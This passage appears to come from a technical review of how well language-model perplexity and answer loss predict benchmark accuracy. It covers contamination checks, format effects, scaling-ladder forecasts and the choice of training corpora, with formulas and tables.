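Despite the correlation of −0.935, many models were too close in bits per character to rank reliably. Falcon-7B had 0.649 bits per character on web text and scored 47.9% on the knowledge tests, while Llama-2-70B had 0.527 and scored 63.1%. That is a gain of about 1.2 points for each decrease of 0.01 bits. At that rate, the typical error of 1.9 points corresponds to about 0.015 bits, and many neighbouring models differed by less than that.

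Sampling error in the text was a much smaller problem. In the knowledge area, the correlation strengthened as the sample grew from 50,000 characters and levelled off at about 3 million. A model's result varied by only about 0.002 bits across repeated samples of 131 million characters.

Huang and colleagues restricted the claim to well-trained base models. Poorly trained models score close to chance on many tests, so their results are mostly noise. Loss on ordinary text may no longer reflect what instruction-tuned models can do. The restriction excludes most of the models people use, but still covers the well-trained base models that someone might finetune.

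### The text has to match the test

The correlations were much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired mathematics tests with web text, or knowledge tests with code. For example, Llama-2-70B predicted web text better than Mixtral 8x7B (0.527 bits per character against 0.559), but Mixtral predicted mathematics papers better (0.394 against 0.429). Both models scored about 63% on the knowledge tests, while Mixtral scored 48.9% on the mathematics tests and Llama scored 40.4%.

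Smaller mismatches between the scored text and the test also weakened the correlation. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its correlation with loss was −0.890 on web text and −0.930 on a small collection of textbooks. Among the coding tests, DS-1000 had the strongest correlation. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its focus on data-science code, which makes up much of the recent Python on GitHub.

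Some questions need more than one skill. In one experiment, models solved the GSM8K mathematics problems by writing short programs, and a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than either text alone. Similarly, a mixture of clinical and administrative text might predict scores on medical billing questions better than medical journals alone, but these studies didn't test this.

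In all of these cases, the text only roughly matched the benchmark. The mathematics text came from research papers, while GSM8K contains school problems, yet the correlation was still −0.922. It apparently matters more that the text involves related skills than that it resembles the questions.

### Contamination and test practice

The three Qwen models did far better on mathematics than the line implied. Qwen-14B and Llama-1-30B predicted mathematics papers about equally well, at 0.450 and 0.456 bits per character, but Qwen-14B averaged 46.5% on the tests and Llama-1-30B averaged 30.0%.

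Huang and colleagues suspected contamination and checked for it with a method called Min-K% Prob. For each test question, they averaged the loss on the 20% of tokens to which a model gave the lowest probability. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprising tokens, so an unusually low average suggests that the model has seen the text before. The Qwen models had far lower averages than the others on GSM8K and MATH, which implied that Qwen's training data included the practice questions of both tests and the test questions of MATH.

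The Qwen models' results on mathematics papers were ordinary, so their low averages are less likely to reflect exceptional skill at mathematical writing. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out when fitting the line, so the correlation of −0.953 describes only the remaining models.

Measuring perplexity on the running text of new papers revealed these outliers, because memorising a test does little to help a model predict that text. Perplexity on the test's own question-answer pairs might have hidden them. A model that has memorised the answers will predict them well and answer correctly, so its perplexity and score will agree, but both will overstate how well it would do on new questions.

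Training on the scored text lowers a model's perplexity without raising its test scores. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model released in March 2024, had the lowest bits per character on code of any general-purpose model, at 0.244, but scored 35.1% on the coding tests. Qwen-72B had 0.256 bits per character and scored 44.7%. The code dates from June to September 2023, so Jamba's developer could have trained on it, but an unusual mix of skills would produce the same pattern.

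Practice with a test's format can also move a model's score away from the linear trend between text prediction and test scores. Huang and colleagues used the cloze style for MMLU in their main results. The correlation was markedly weaker with the usual style, which lists the answer options. Switching from cloze to the usual style raised Yi-34B from 55.0% to 76.4% and Llama-2-70B from 54.6% to 69.4%, even though Llama predicted web text better. Falcon-7B fell from 41.9% to 27.7%, close to guessing.

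Huang and colleagues interpret the large gains as possible overfitting to multiple-choice tests. They may be right, but picking an answer from a list of options is also a real skill that a user may need. They chose the cloze style, which favours a strong correlation, so anyone who tests models in the usual way should expect a weaker one.

### Newer code models leave the line

A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with several newer code models and found no clear relationship. They suggest that the models' test scores had become a poor guide to their ability, for two reasons. Some developers add instruction data to pretraining, which raises scores on familiar kinds of test. Other base models can solve a problem but lose marks for returning nothing, writing a placeholder such as "TODO", or formatting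 the answer in a way the marking program cannot read.

Their remedy, "format annealing", is a short round of training that is the same for every model:

1. They collected 4,995 examples of coding tasks with answers, from public sources that the models had probably seen in pretraining. The aim was to teach the answer format without adding new knowledge.
2. They removed placeholders and rewrote the examples in the format of the tests.
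3. They trained each model for up to four passes through the examples.
4. After each pass, they checked the model's answers on a Python test and stopped once no more than about 1% were empty.

Empty answers fell from 136 to 1 for StarCoder2-3B and from 13 to 4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. After this step, the models' scores are closer to the results of a very light finetuning and are no longer zero-shot scores of the original base models. Train-before-test comparisons, including one of 61 models, apply the same idea to tests in general.

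Xuyang and colleagues also replaced the three Python tests with a broader set covering several programming languages and four kinds of task: writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. The scored text was 17 million characters of code in nine languages, 41% of it Python, from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024.

Bits per character then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the models' overall score. A second collection of code, from private projects, gave the same correlation with a larger error. If the logarithm of the score follows a straight line, the score itself follows a curve:

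score = exp(a − b × bits per character)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. Equal falls in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. For example, if a fall of 0.05 bits raises the score from 20% to 25%, the next fall of 0.05 raises it to about 31%. The curve cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

Xuyang and colleagues argue that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They report an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but the two may not be comparable, because an error in a score and an error in its logarithm have different units. The older coding results also look linear. From Falcon-7B to Mistral-7B, bits per character fell from 0.393 to 0.310 and the average score rose by 21 points. From Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-Coder-33B, bits per character fell by a similar amount, to 0.225, and the score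 rose by another 22 points. On the exponential curve, the second rise would have been far larger than the first.

The dispute over whether the relationship is a line or a curve does not affect ranking, because both slope downwards and so put the models in the same order. Ranking errors come only from scatter around the line or curve.

It is harder to say whether equal preparation reduced that scatter. Xuyang and colleagues report that weaker models such as CodeLlama-7B moved towards the curve once they stopped making format errors, and that some models with inflated scores also moved towards it. The first change makes sense, but it is less clear how a few thousand formatting examples would remove the advantage of a model that had memorised test answers.

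Xuyang and colleagues also changed the tests and the set of models when they introduced format annealing, and they give no correlation for the same models on the same tests before this extra training. The strong correlation may therefore come as much from averaging over more tests as from format annealing. Results for single tasks support this, because they fit the curve noticeably less well than the overall score does, and those for code repair are especially scattered. Results for Python fit well, but those for SQL, a language for querying databases, fit poorly. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that the fit is not accurate enough to calculate a model's score from its bits per character.

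### Which web pages predict which tests?

Huang and colleagues chose the text for each area by judgement. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) chose text empirically instead. They measured the bits per byte of 90 models from a public leaderboard on pages from 9,841 websites, then looked for websites where models with lower bits per byte tended to have better test scores.

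For each website and each test, they computed a score by comparing all pairs of models:

γ = Σ sign(error of k − error of l) × (loss rank of k − loss rank of l)

The sum runs over every pair of models k and l. The first factor in each term is +1 if model k makes more errors on the test than model l, and −1 if it makes fewer. The second is positive if k has the higher loss on the website. A website where the worse model usually has the higher loss gets a large positive γ. Using ranks instead of raw losses prevents a few extreme losses from dominating the result.

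Thrush and colleagues turned these scores into weights by giving the websites with the highest γ as much weight as the amount of text allowed. A model's predicted position on a test is the weighted average of its loss ranks. To check the predictions, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the models, computed the weights from the rest and predicted the order of those set aside.

The predictions were good, with R² between 0.78 and 0.93 on eight tests. But the plain average loss over all the websites did almost as well:

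| Test | Weighted websites (R²) | Average of all websites (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| LAMBADA in German | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| LAMBADA in Spanish | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LAMBADA in French | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| LAMBADA in Italian | 0.92 | 0.92 |

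The weighted version did better on seven of the eight tests, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.035), although no single difference was statistically significant. Most of the predictive power therefore came from general skill at predicting web text, and choosing the right websites added a little.

The choice of models made prediction easier. They ranged from 33 million to 9 billion parameters, and many were partly trained checkpoints of a single model, Pythia. Across models that differ this much in size and amount of training, loss on almost any website will track scores on almost any test. Some of the models set aside for testing were also probably closely related to those used to compute the weights. The predictions were less accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as Microsoft's Phi models. They may also be less accurate for models specialised for medicine, whose training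 data is unusual by design.

Some of the websites with the highest γ were not about the test's subject. For ARC Easy, the top ten included the websites of two children's hospitals and an optometry practice. For SciQ, they included a mathematics tutoring site and a wedding business. Clear explanatory writing may matter more than topic, or which ten sites ranked highest, out of almost ten thousand, may be partly luck.

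For the four tests of English, the method selected text that was about 99% English, compared with 63% of the whole collection. Thrush and colleagues also trained new 160-million-parameter models on the selected text, and these outperformed models trained on a random selection. The correlations therefore carried some information about which text helps with which test, but selecting training text is a different use from ranking finished models.

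### One model on several datasets

Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, tested the related question of whether a single model answers better in the fields whose text it predicts better. They used questions whose answers are passages copied from a supplied document, drawn from five datasets covering Wikipedia articles, film plots, COVID-19 research, legal contracts and technical support. They measured perplexity on all the documents and questions in each dataset, but did not score the answers separately. They then compared perplexity with F1, a measure of how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

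| Model | Correlation between perplexity and F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.17 |
| RoBERTa | −0.48 |
| Falcon | −0.77 |
| Platypus | −0.90 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the trend lines confirm their hypothesis that higher perplexity goes with lower performance. All four lines slope downward, as predicted, but each is based on no more than five datasets. With five points, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for Platypus is. In addition, BERT and RoBERTa predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so their perplexity is not the same quantity as that of a model that predicts the next token.

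BERT's F1 fell from 88 on Wikipedia to 69 on film plots, 42 on COVID-19 research, 15 on contracts and 9 on technical support. Perplexity may have nothing to do with this decline, because the datasets differ in much more than their field. An average Wikipedia passage had about 750 characters, a film plot 3,800, a COVID-19 document 32,000, a technical document 51,000 and a contract 65,000. F1 fell as length increased, except that BERT scored higher on contracts than on the shorter technical documents. BERT had also been trained on questions from the Wikipedia dataset but not from the others.

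Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested the idea on a more varied collection, the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-bench Lite, which range from logic puzzles to identifying films from emoji. The hypothesis was that a model does better on tasks that resemble its training data. Perplexity was one of several measures of that resemblance, and they computed it for both questions and answers.

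Neither had a significant correlation with performance for any of the three models. Pythia-6.9B even tended to score better on tasks with a higher answer perplexity (a Spearman correlation of 0.44), though that could be chance. The other measures of resemblance, such as shared vocabulary, also gave no significant result after Yauney and colleagues corrected for the number of correlations they tested.

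They then kept the task the same and changed only the language. Pythia had to classify posts as coming from an online forum about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. Pythia, trained mostly on English text, did best on the English posts and worse on translations into six other languages. Its performance declined gradually as they translated more of each post. Resemblance to the training data, measured here by token frequency, does matter when the task stays the same.

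In a further experiment, the model had to predict whether posts from the same kind of source were made before or after noon. The text was about as familiar to the model as before, but its accuracy was no better than guessing, since text can be familiar without containing the information needed to answer the question.

Difficulty confounds any comparison of this kind. The predictability of a field's writing and the difficulty of a dataset's questions can vary independently, and both change when one model is tested on several datasets. They stay fixed when several models are tested on the same dataset.

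Yauney and colleagues say that they have not disproved the hypothesis. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the scores of a model that does badly on every task can't show much of a pattern. Still, their results and the confounded trend lines of Sengupta and colleagues give little reason to use perplexity to decide which field a model is good at.

### Field knowledge or model size?

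Model size confounds the comparison between models. Huang and colleagues published every model's bits per character and scores, grouped by size, so we can count how often the model with lower bits per character in a pair scores higher. The counts below exclude ties and cover the 16 general-purpose models other than Qwen, in four groups: 6–7, 13–15, 30–40 and 50–72 billion parameters.

| Which pairs, and how to choose | Knowledge tests | Coding tests | Mathematics tests |
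|---|---|---|---|
| Different size groups: pick the larger model | 88 of 91 (97%) | 80 of 91 (88%) | 77 of 90 (86%) |
| Different size groups: lower loss on matching text | 88 of 91 (97%) | 86 of 91 (95%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |
| Same size group: lower loss on web text | 22 of 29 (76%) | 17 of 29 (59%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Same size group: lower loss on matching text | 22 of 29 (76%) | 25 of 29 (86%) | 26 of 28 (93%) |

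The last two rows are the same for the knowledge tests because web text is their matching text. Across size groups, picking the model with the lower loss worked no better than picking the larger model. Within a group, the loss still helped, but among the five largest models it ordered only 5 of 10 pairs correctly. Those models' average scores were within 2.2 points of one another, so noise in the tests may explain much of the misordering.

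The evidence for ranking models by field is much stronger in coding and mathematics. Among models of similar size, perplexity on web text ranked pairs little better than guessing, while perplexity on code and mathematics papers ranked most pairs correctly. General ability cannot explain this difference, because both rows use the same models and test scores and differ only in the text used to measure perplexity. The results for specialised models also support ranking by field. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B had slightly fewer bits per character on code than Falcon-40B (0.316 against 0.320) and scored higher on the coding tests (32.0% against 20.7%), with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

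The counts are small, and the pairs overlap because each model appears in several of them. Perplexity may also rank models more reliably in code and mathematics than in most fields, since developers differ widely in how much of each they include in their training data. If most developers draw on similar medical or legal text, models of the same size will differ less in those fields, and the ranking will be less reliable.

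These models also don't represent the current market. Patel and colleagues found a weak correlation for recent reasoning models, but they used general web text, which was also a poor predictor here among models of similar size. Perplexity on text from the right field might have ranked those models better, but their accuracy also depends on long chains of reasoning that ordinary text rarely contains.

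## Does the likelihood of correct answers forecast accuracy at larger scale?

On some tests, a developer who trains a series of small models on the same text can use their loss on the correct answers to forecast a much larger model's accuracy. The forecast is often within about 2 percentage points, but on a few tests it is off by 10. This loss can also help a developer choose between training corpora while the models are too small to score much above guessing. Accuracy becomes the better guide as the models approach full size.

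### A forecast in two steps

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed forecasts of this kind in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, one for each combination of four sizes (from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of training data (20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter). They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two larger OLMo 2 models trained on the same mixture of text, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

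The scored text was the wording of the correct option, in bits per byte, given the question and five worked examples. These are therefore few-shot results. The first step relates this answer loss, L, to the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as it trains on more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The second step turns the loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

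accuracy(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets its steepness, and a and b set its upper and lower limits. At high loss the curve is flat near the accuracy of random guessing, and at low loss it levels off near 100%. The constants in both formulas are fitted separately for each test.

Bhagia and colleagues fitted the second formula to about 1,400 checkpoints from the small models' training runs. They smoothed the results over neighbouring checkpoints, dropped the first tenth of each run and added an artificial point at which zero loss gives 100% accuracy. On each test, checkpoints from models of all four sizes fell close to one curve. So with the training text fixed, models with the same answer loss had about the same accuracy, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training for longer.

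The published constants for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, show how the forecast works for the 7-billion-parameter model:

1. The parameter term is 38.07 / (6.89 × 10⁹)^0.23 = 0.208.
2. The training-text term is 100.09 / (3.95 × 10¹²)^0.24 = 0.095.
3. The forecast loss is 0.208 + 0.095 + 0.45 = 0.753 bits per byte.
4. The forecast accuracy is 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83 × (0.753 − 0.62))) = 0.515, or 51.5%.

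The model actually scored about 49%. Most of the gap comes from rounding in the published constants, and the paper's own forecast was off by only 0.6 points. The same calculation gives the largest ladder model a loss of 0.94 and an accuracy of about 39%, so the forecast extrapolates well beyond the scores it was fitted on. In this part of the curve, an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 0.8 points.

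Training the whole ladder took 3.2% of the computation used to train the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.3% of that for the 13-billion-parameter model, and less than 1% of the two combined. Much smaller ladders did worse, and with only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's computation, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. For a fixed amount of computation, adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

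### Where the forecasts miss

Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing answer loss with the loss on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points:

| Test | Questions | Answer loss, 7B | Answer loss, 13B | Web-text loss, 7B | Web-text loss, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
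| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Average of the eight | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Averaged over all eight tests, web-page loss gave better forecasts than answer loss, even though the web pages contain no marked-out questions. This advantage comes entirely from the two ARC tests. On the other six, answer loss had an average error of 2.0 points for both models, while web-page loss had an average error of 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger.

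Bhagia and colleagues still recommend answer loss as the general rule. It did best on MMLU and HellaSwag, which give the most trustworthy results because they have many questions. They also expect web-text loss to work less well on tests from unfamiliar fields. That seems reasonable for a medical or legal test, though none of the eight tests checks it. When models share a design and training text, their losses on almost any text fall together as they grow, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about which text to score.

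The ARC forecasts went wrong mainly in the first step, which overestimated the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by 7% on ARC Challenge and 13% on ARC Easy. The second step added to the error, because even with the model's true loss, the sigmoid missed its accuracy by 7.6% and 4.5% of the actual score, respectively.

Noise might give advance warning of such failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much answer loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tests, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the correlation depends on one test, WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is only about 0.33. Bhagia and colleagues had excluded WinoGrande and BoolQ from their eight main tests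 because they were noisy, so the average errors in the table describe tests that already looked fairly predictable.

Accuracy depends on the wrong options too, so Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes them:

loss over options = L(correct) + log Σ exp(−L(option))

This measure is the negative logarithm of the correct option's share of the probability. Its true values for the large models predicted accuracy slightly better than answer loss did, with an average relative error of 2.75% against 3.6%. But the complete two-step forecasts were much worse on the largest tests, missing MMLU accuracy by 9.0 and 10.4 points.

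However, this loss varies over a very narrow range. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 nats corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. An error of 0.6% in forecasting the loss became an error of 2.9% in accuracy. A proxy that is more closely related to accuracy can therefore still give worse forecasts if it has to be forecast very precisely.

All of these forecasts are for the cloze style. When the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter, small models only guess, so a ladder of them shows no trend to fit. Bhagia and colleagues instead fitted the second step to checkpoints of the large models, and then forecast MMLU to within 0.4 points. This required about half of the 7-billion-parameter model's training run and a quarter of the 13-billion-parameter model's, so it loses most of the compute savings.

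### Steadier than accuracy

Small models' accuracy is often too noisy to guide decisions. Heineman and colleagues tested whether bits per byte on the correct answer is steadier. They define a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its final checkpoints, also divided by the average. A high signal-to-noise ratio means that differences between models are large compared with the random variation in a single model's score.

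They calculated this ratio for models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the 25 corpora of Magnusson and colleagues. They also counted how often models with 150 million parameters put a pair of corpora in the same order as the larger models did:

| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same order, usual score | Same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
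| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
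| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

The gains are largest in mathematics and code, where small models solve almost nothing and their scores barely differ. Across all 30 tests, bits per byte improved the agreement between small and large models on 90% and reduced the error in forecasting the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores on 73%. But the forecasting error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, a set of quiz questions.

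Heineman and colleagues' formula for agreement uses the same measure at both sizes, so the last column appears to show that small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte, not their accuracy. The same applies to their result for MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, where models with only 60 million parameters put 86.6% of the pairs in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models, with both sizes measured in bits per byte.

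Noise can also be reduced without changing the measure. When Heineman and colleagues averaged each model's score over its last few checkpoints, agreement on the 30-test average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only 16 MMLU subjects with high signal-to-noise ratios gave agreement 2.6 points higher than using the full test. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so these errors may be one cause of noise.

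### Choosing a training corpus

Magnusson and colleagues ran the more demanding test, using small models' probabilities to predict which corpus would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. Their 1,050 models cover 14 sizes, from 4 million parameters upwards, and three random starting points for each corpus. The target was always accuracy in the cloze style. They compared five measures on the small models. For example, suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones have 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05:

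| Measure | Value in the example | Effect of a more probable wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | None |
| Total probability of all options | 0.75 | Raises the value |
| Correct option's share of that total | 0.40 | Lowers the value |
| Margin over the most probable wrong option | −0.05 | Lowers the value, if it is the most probable one |
| Accuracy | 0 | Can turn a correct answer into a wrong one |

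The probability of the correct option is closely related to answer perplexity, but Magnusson and colleagues average the length-adjusted probabilities, whereas perplexity averages their logarithms. A few answers to which a model assigns extremely low probability can therefore greatly increase its perplexity but hardly affect the average probability.

For most of the small models, the probability of the correct option and the total probability predicted the better corpus at least as well as any other measure. These two measures were clearly better on five of the ten multiple-choice tests. With 0.01% of the larger models' computation, likelihood measures ranked more than 80% of corpus pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests. On the coding tests, small models' accuracy was little better than chance at predicting the better corpus.

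The same change did not help in mathematics, where the ordering stayed close to chance on two tests. The ordering was correct more than 80% of the time only when Magnusson and colleagues also predicted the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The high agreement that Heineman and colleagues found for mathematics therefore can't be taken as evidence of how well models solve the problems.

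Total probability's success is surprising because the measure also rewards a model for assigning high probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much a model has been exposed to the test's field. If so, the early advantage of both measures comes mostly from familiarity with relevant text, before small models can reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

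The advantage disappeared as the small models approached the target size. Over the last tenfold increase in computation, the two measures that don't penalise wrong options stayed flat and sometimes got worse, while accuracy, the share and the margin tended to overtake them. Magnusson and colleagues do not fully explain the reversal, but two causes seem likely.

Larger models score further above guessing, so their accuracy becomes less noisy, whereas there is a limit to how well the probability of the correct option can predict the target ranking. If both measures were taken on the 1-billion-parameter models themselves, accuracy would reproduce that ranking except for random differences between runs. The probability of the correct option would still misrank any corpus that also raised the probabilities of the wrong options. More computation cannot remove that error, which would explain why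 the measure stopped improving.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried choosing between corpora with eight formulas that extrapolate from several model sizes, including versions of the two-step forecast. For the same amount of computation, none chose better than comparing small models of a single size. A forecast can help predict one model's score without helping with this choice, because models trained on two corpora often differ in score by less than the forecast's error.

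### Perplexity on text and on whole pairs

An earlier study, *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022), compared corpora that differed far more. Shin, Lee and colleagues trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean language model, on seven separate sources, including blogs, news, online communities and encyclopedias. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and used the same tokenizer. They measured perplexity on 70,000 held-out text examples, drawn equally from the seven sources, rather than on question-answer pairs.

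They concluded that perplexity tracked zero-shot results somewhat better than few-shot ones. Seven models form 21 pairs, so we can count from the published scores how often the model with lower perplexity did better:

| Test | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 18 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Topics of news headlines | 16 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Translation, Korean to English | 19 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
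| Translation, English to Korean | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
| All four | 71 of 84 (85%) | 61 of 84 (73%) |

The counts exclude a reading test whose zero-shot and few-shot scores are almost identical in the paper. Half of the difference between the columns comes from the headlines. The model trained on online communities had the second-lowest perplexity and scored 38.1 on headlines with no examples, but only 11.0 with 70 examples in the prompt. Using examples is evidently a separate skill, which models learn much better from some corpora than from others and which perplexity on ordinary text does not measure.

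Measuring perplexity on text from the test's field improved the predictions. If we rank the seven models by their perplexity on news articles alone, the number of correctly ordered pairs on the headlines test rises from 16 to 18 zero-shot and from 11 to 13 few-shot. These are small numbers from a single test, but they agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that the scored text should match the test. The problem hardly arose within one training run, where Shin and colleagues found that few-shot scores improved steadily as perplexity fell.

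Pair perplexity has had much less testing. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* reports it for PubMedQA, along with average accuracy on 15 general tests. Its ordinarily trained models range from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and from 10 to 300 billion training tokens. Among 23 of them, the model with lower PubMedQA perplexity had higher average accuracy in 236 of 250 model pairs (94%). Perplexity on held-out educational web pages did better, misranking at most 5 pairs, compared with 14 for PubMedQA. Models that differ so much in size and training are easy to rank with almost any text.

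Comparing models of the same size is a harder test of whether perplexity predicts accuracy. The study trained many models with 1.7 billion parameters partly to imitate another model, and it reports the best setting separately for perplexity and for accuracy. In ten cases, both figures come from the same setting. When these ten are compared in pairs, the model with the larger improvement in PubMedQA perplexity also had the larger improvement in accuracy in 36 of 44 pairs (82%). However, one model's accuracy fell by 0.4% although its perplexity improved by 1.3%, and another's accuracy rose by 1.3% although its perplexity worsened by 0.2%.

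So pair perplexity and accuracy mostly moved together, but the study cannot show whether pair perplexity on biomedical questions predicts biomedical accuracy. Its only medical test was MedMCQA, on which the models scored between 22% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### How often is the relationship irregular?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) challenges these forecasts most directly. It re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had forecast average performance from perplexity on general text. As perplexity fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tests (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

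Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of scored text can reverse a comparison between corpora. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when perplexity was measured on web pages, but later when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both cases. Training on a corpus with little code probably raises a model's perplexity on code without making it worse at conversation.

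Results on the same test also varied between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in one set of models but followed a clean trend in the models of Magnusson and colleagues. The two studies differed in model design and test format, including the number of answer choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the Magnusson models, apparently because those models covered too narrow a range of perplexity.

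Two differences weaken this evidence against the ladder method. Lourie and colleagues scored general text and code, while the ladder scores the test's own answers, so the reversal on CoQA isn't direct evidence against it. They also count a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but the ladder's second step assumes that shape, so a sigmoid might fit some of the 28 irregular tests.

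Neither reply covers every case. A sigmoid always moves in one direction, so it cannot describe a score that rises and then falls. Fitting one also requires small models that already score above chance, because models that only guess don't show where improvement begins. The ladder's errors of 8 to 11 points on the ARC tests show that measuring the likelihood of correct answers is not enough to make a test predictable. Lourie and colleagues describe the forecasts as unreliable under current practice but accept that better methods may fix this. They advise plotting the relationship for each test and checking that it holds before relying on it.

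### Forecasting accuracy without the loss

A different objection is that the intermediate loss is unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, forecast accuracy directly from C, the amount of computation used in training:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. On a test with four options, for example, an accuracy of 62.5% gives Q = 0.5, so −log(Q) is 0.693. If ten times as much computation halves −log(Q) to 0.347, Q rises to 0.707 and accuracy to 78%. The formula has only two constants to fit for each test. It assumes a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, but a longer version lets that number vary.

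Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computation as the runs used to fit it. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 points. The error was below 1 point on ARC Challenge and SciQ, 3.0 on HellaSwag and 5.6 on GSM8K. They report that the formula extrapolated better than the two-step route on their models, and argue that this is because the two-step route's errors in forecasting the loss carry over into its accuracy forecasts.

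The ladder's results on ARC fit that explanation, since most of the error arose in the first step. But the two papers' error figures are not directly comparable, because Bhagia and colleagues' target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest ladder model, a far longer extrapolation than the other paper's 6.7 times.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried a one-step formula and found it less robust than the two-step version, with larger errors on four of the eight tests. On CommonsenseQA, it predicted no benefit from a larger model. The one-step formula had seven constants to fit with only 16 finished models, while the second step of the two-step version could be fitted with 1,400 checkpoints. A direct forecast probably works best with a short formula and many finished runs, and an intermediate loss helps more when there are few runs.

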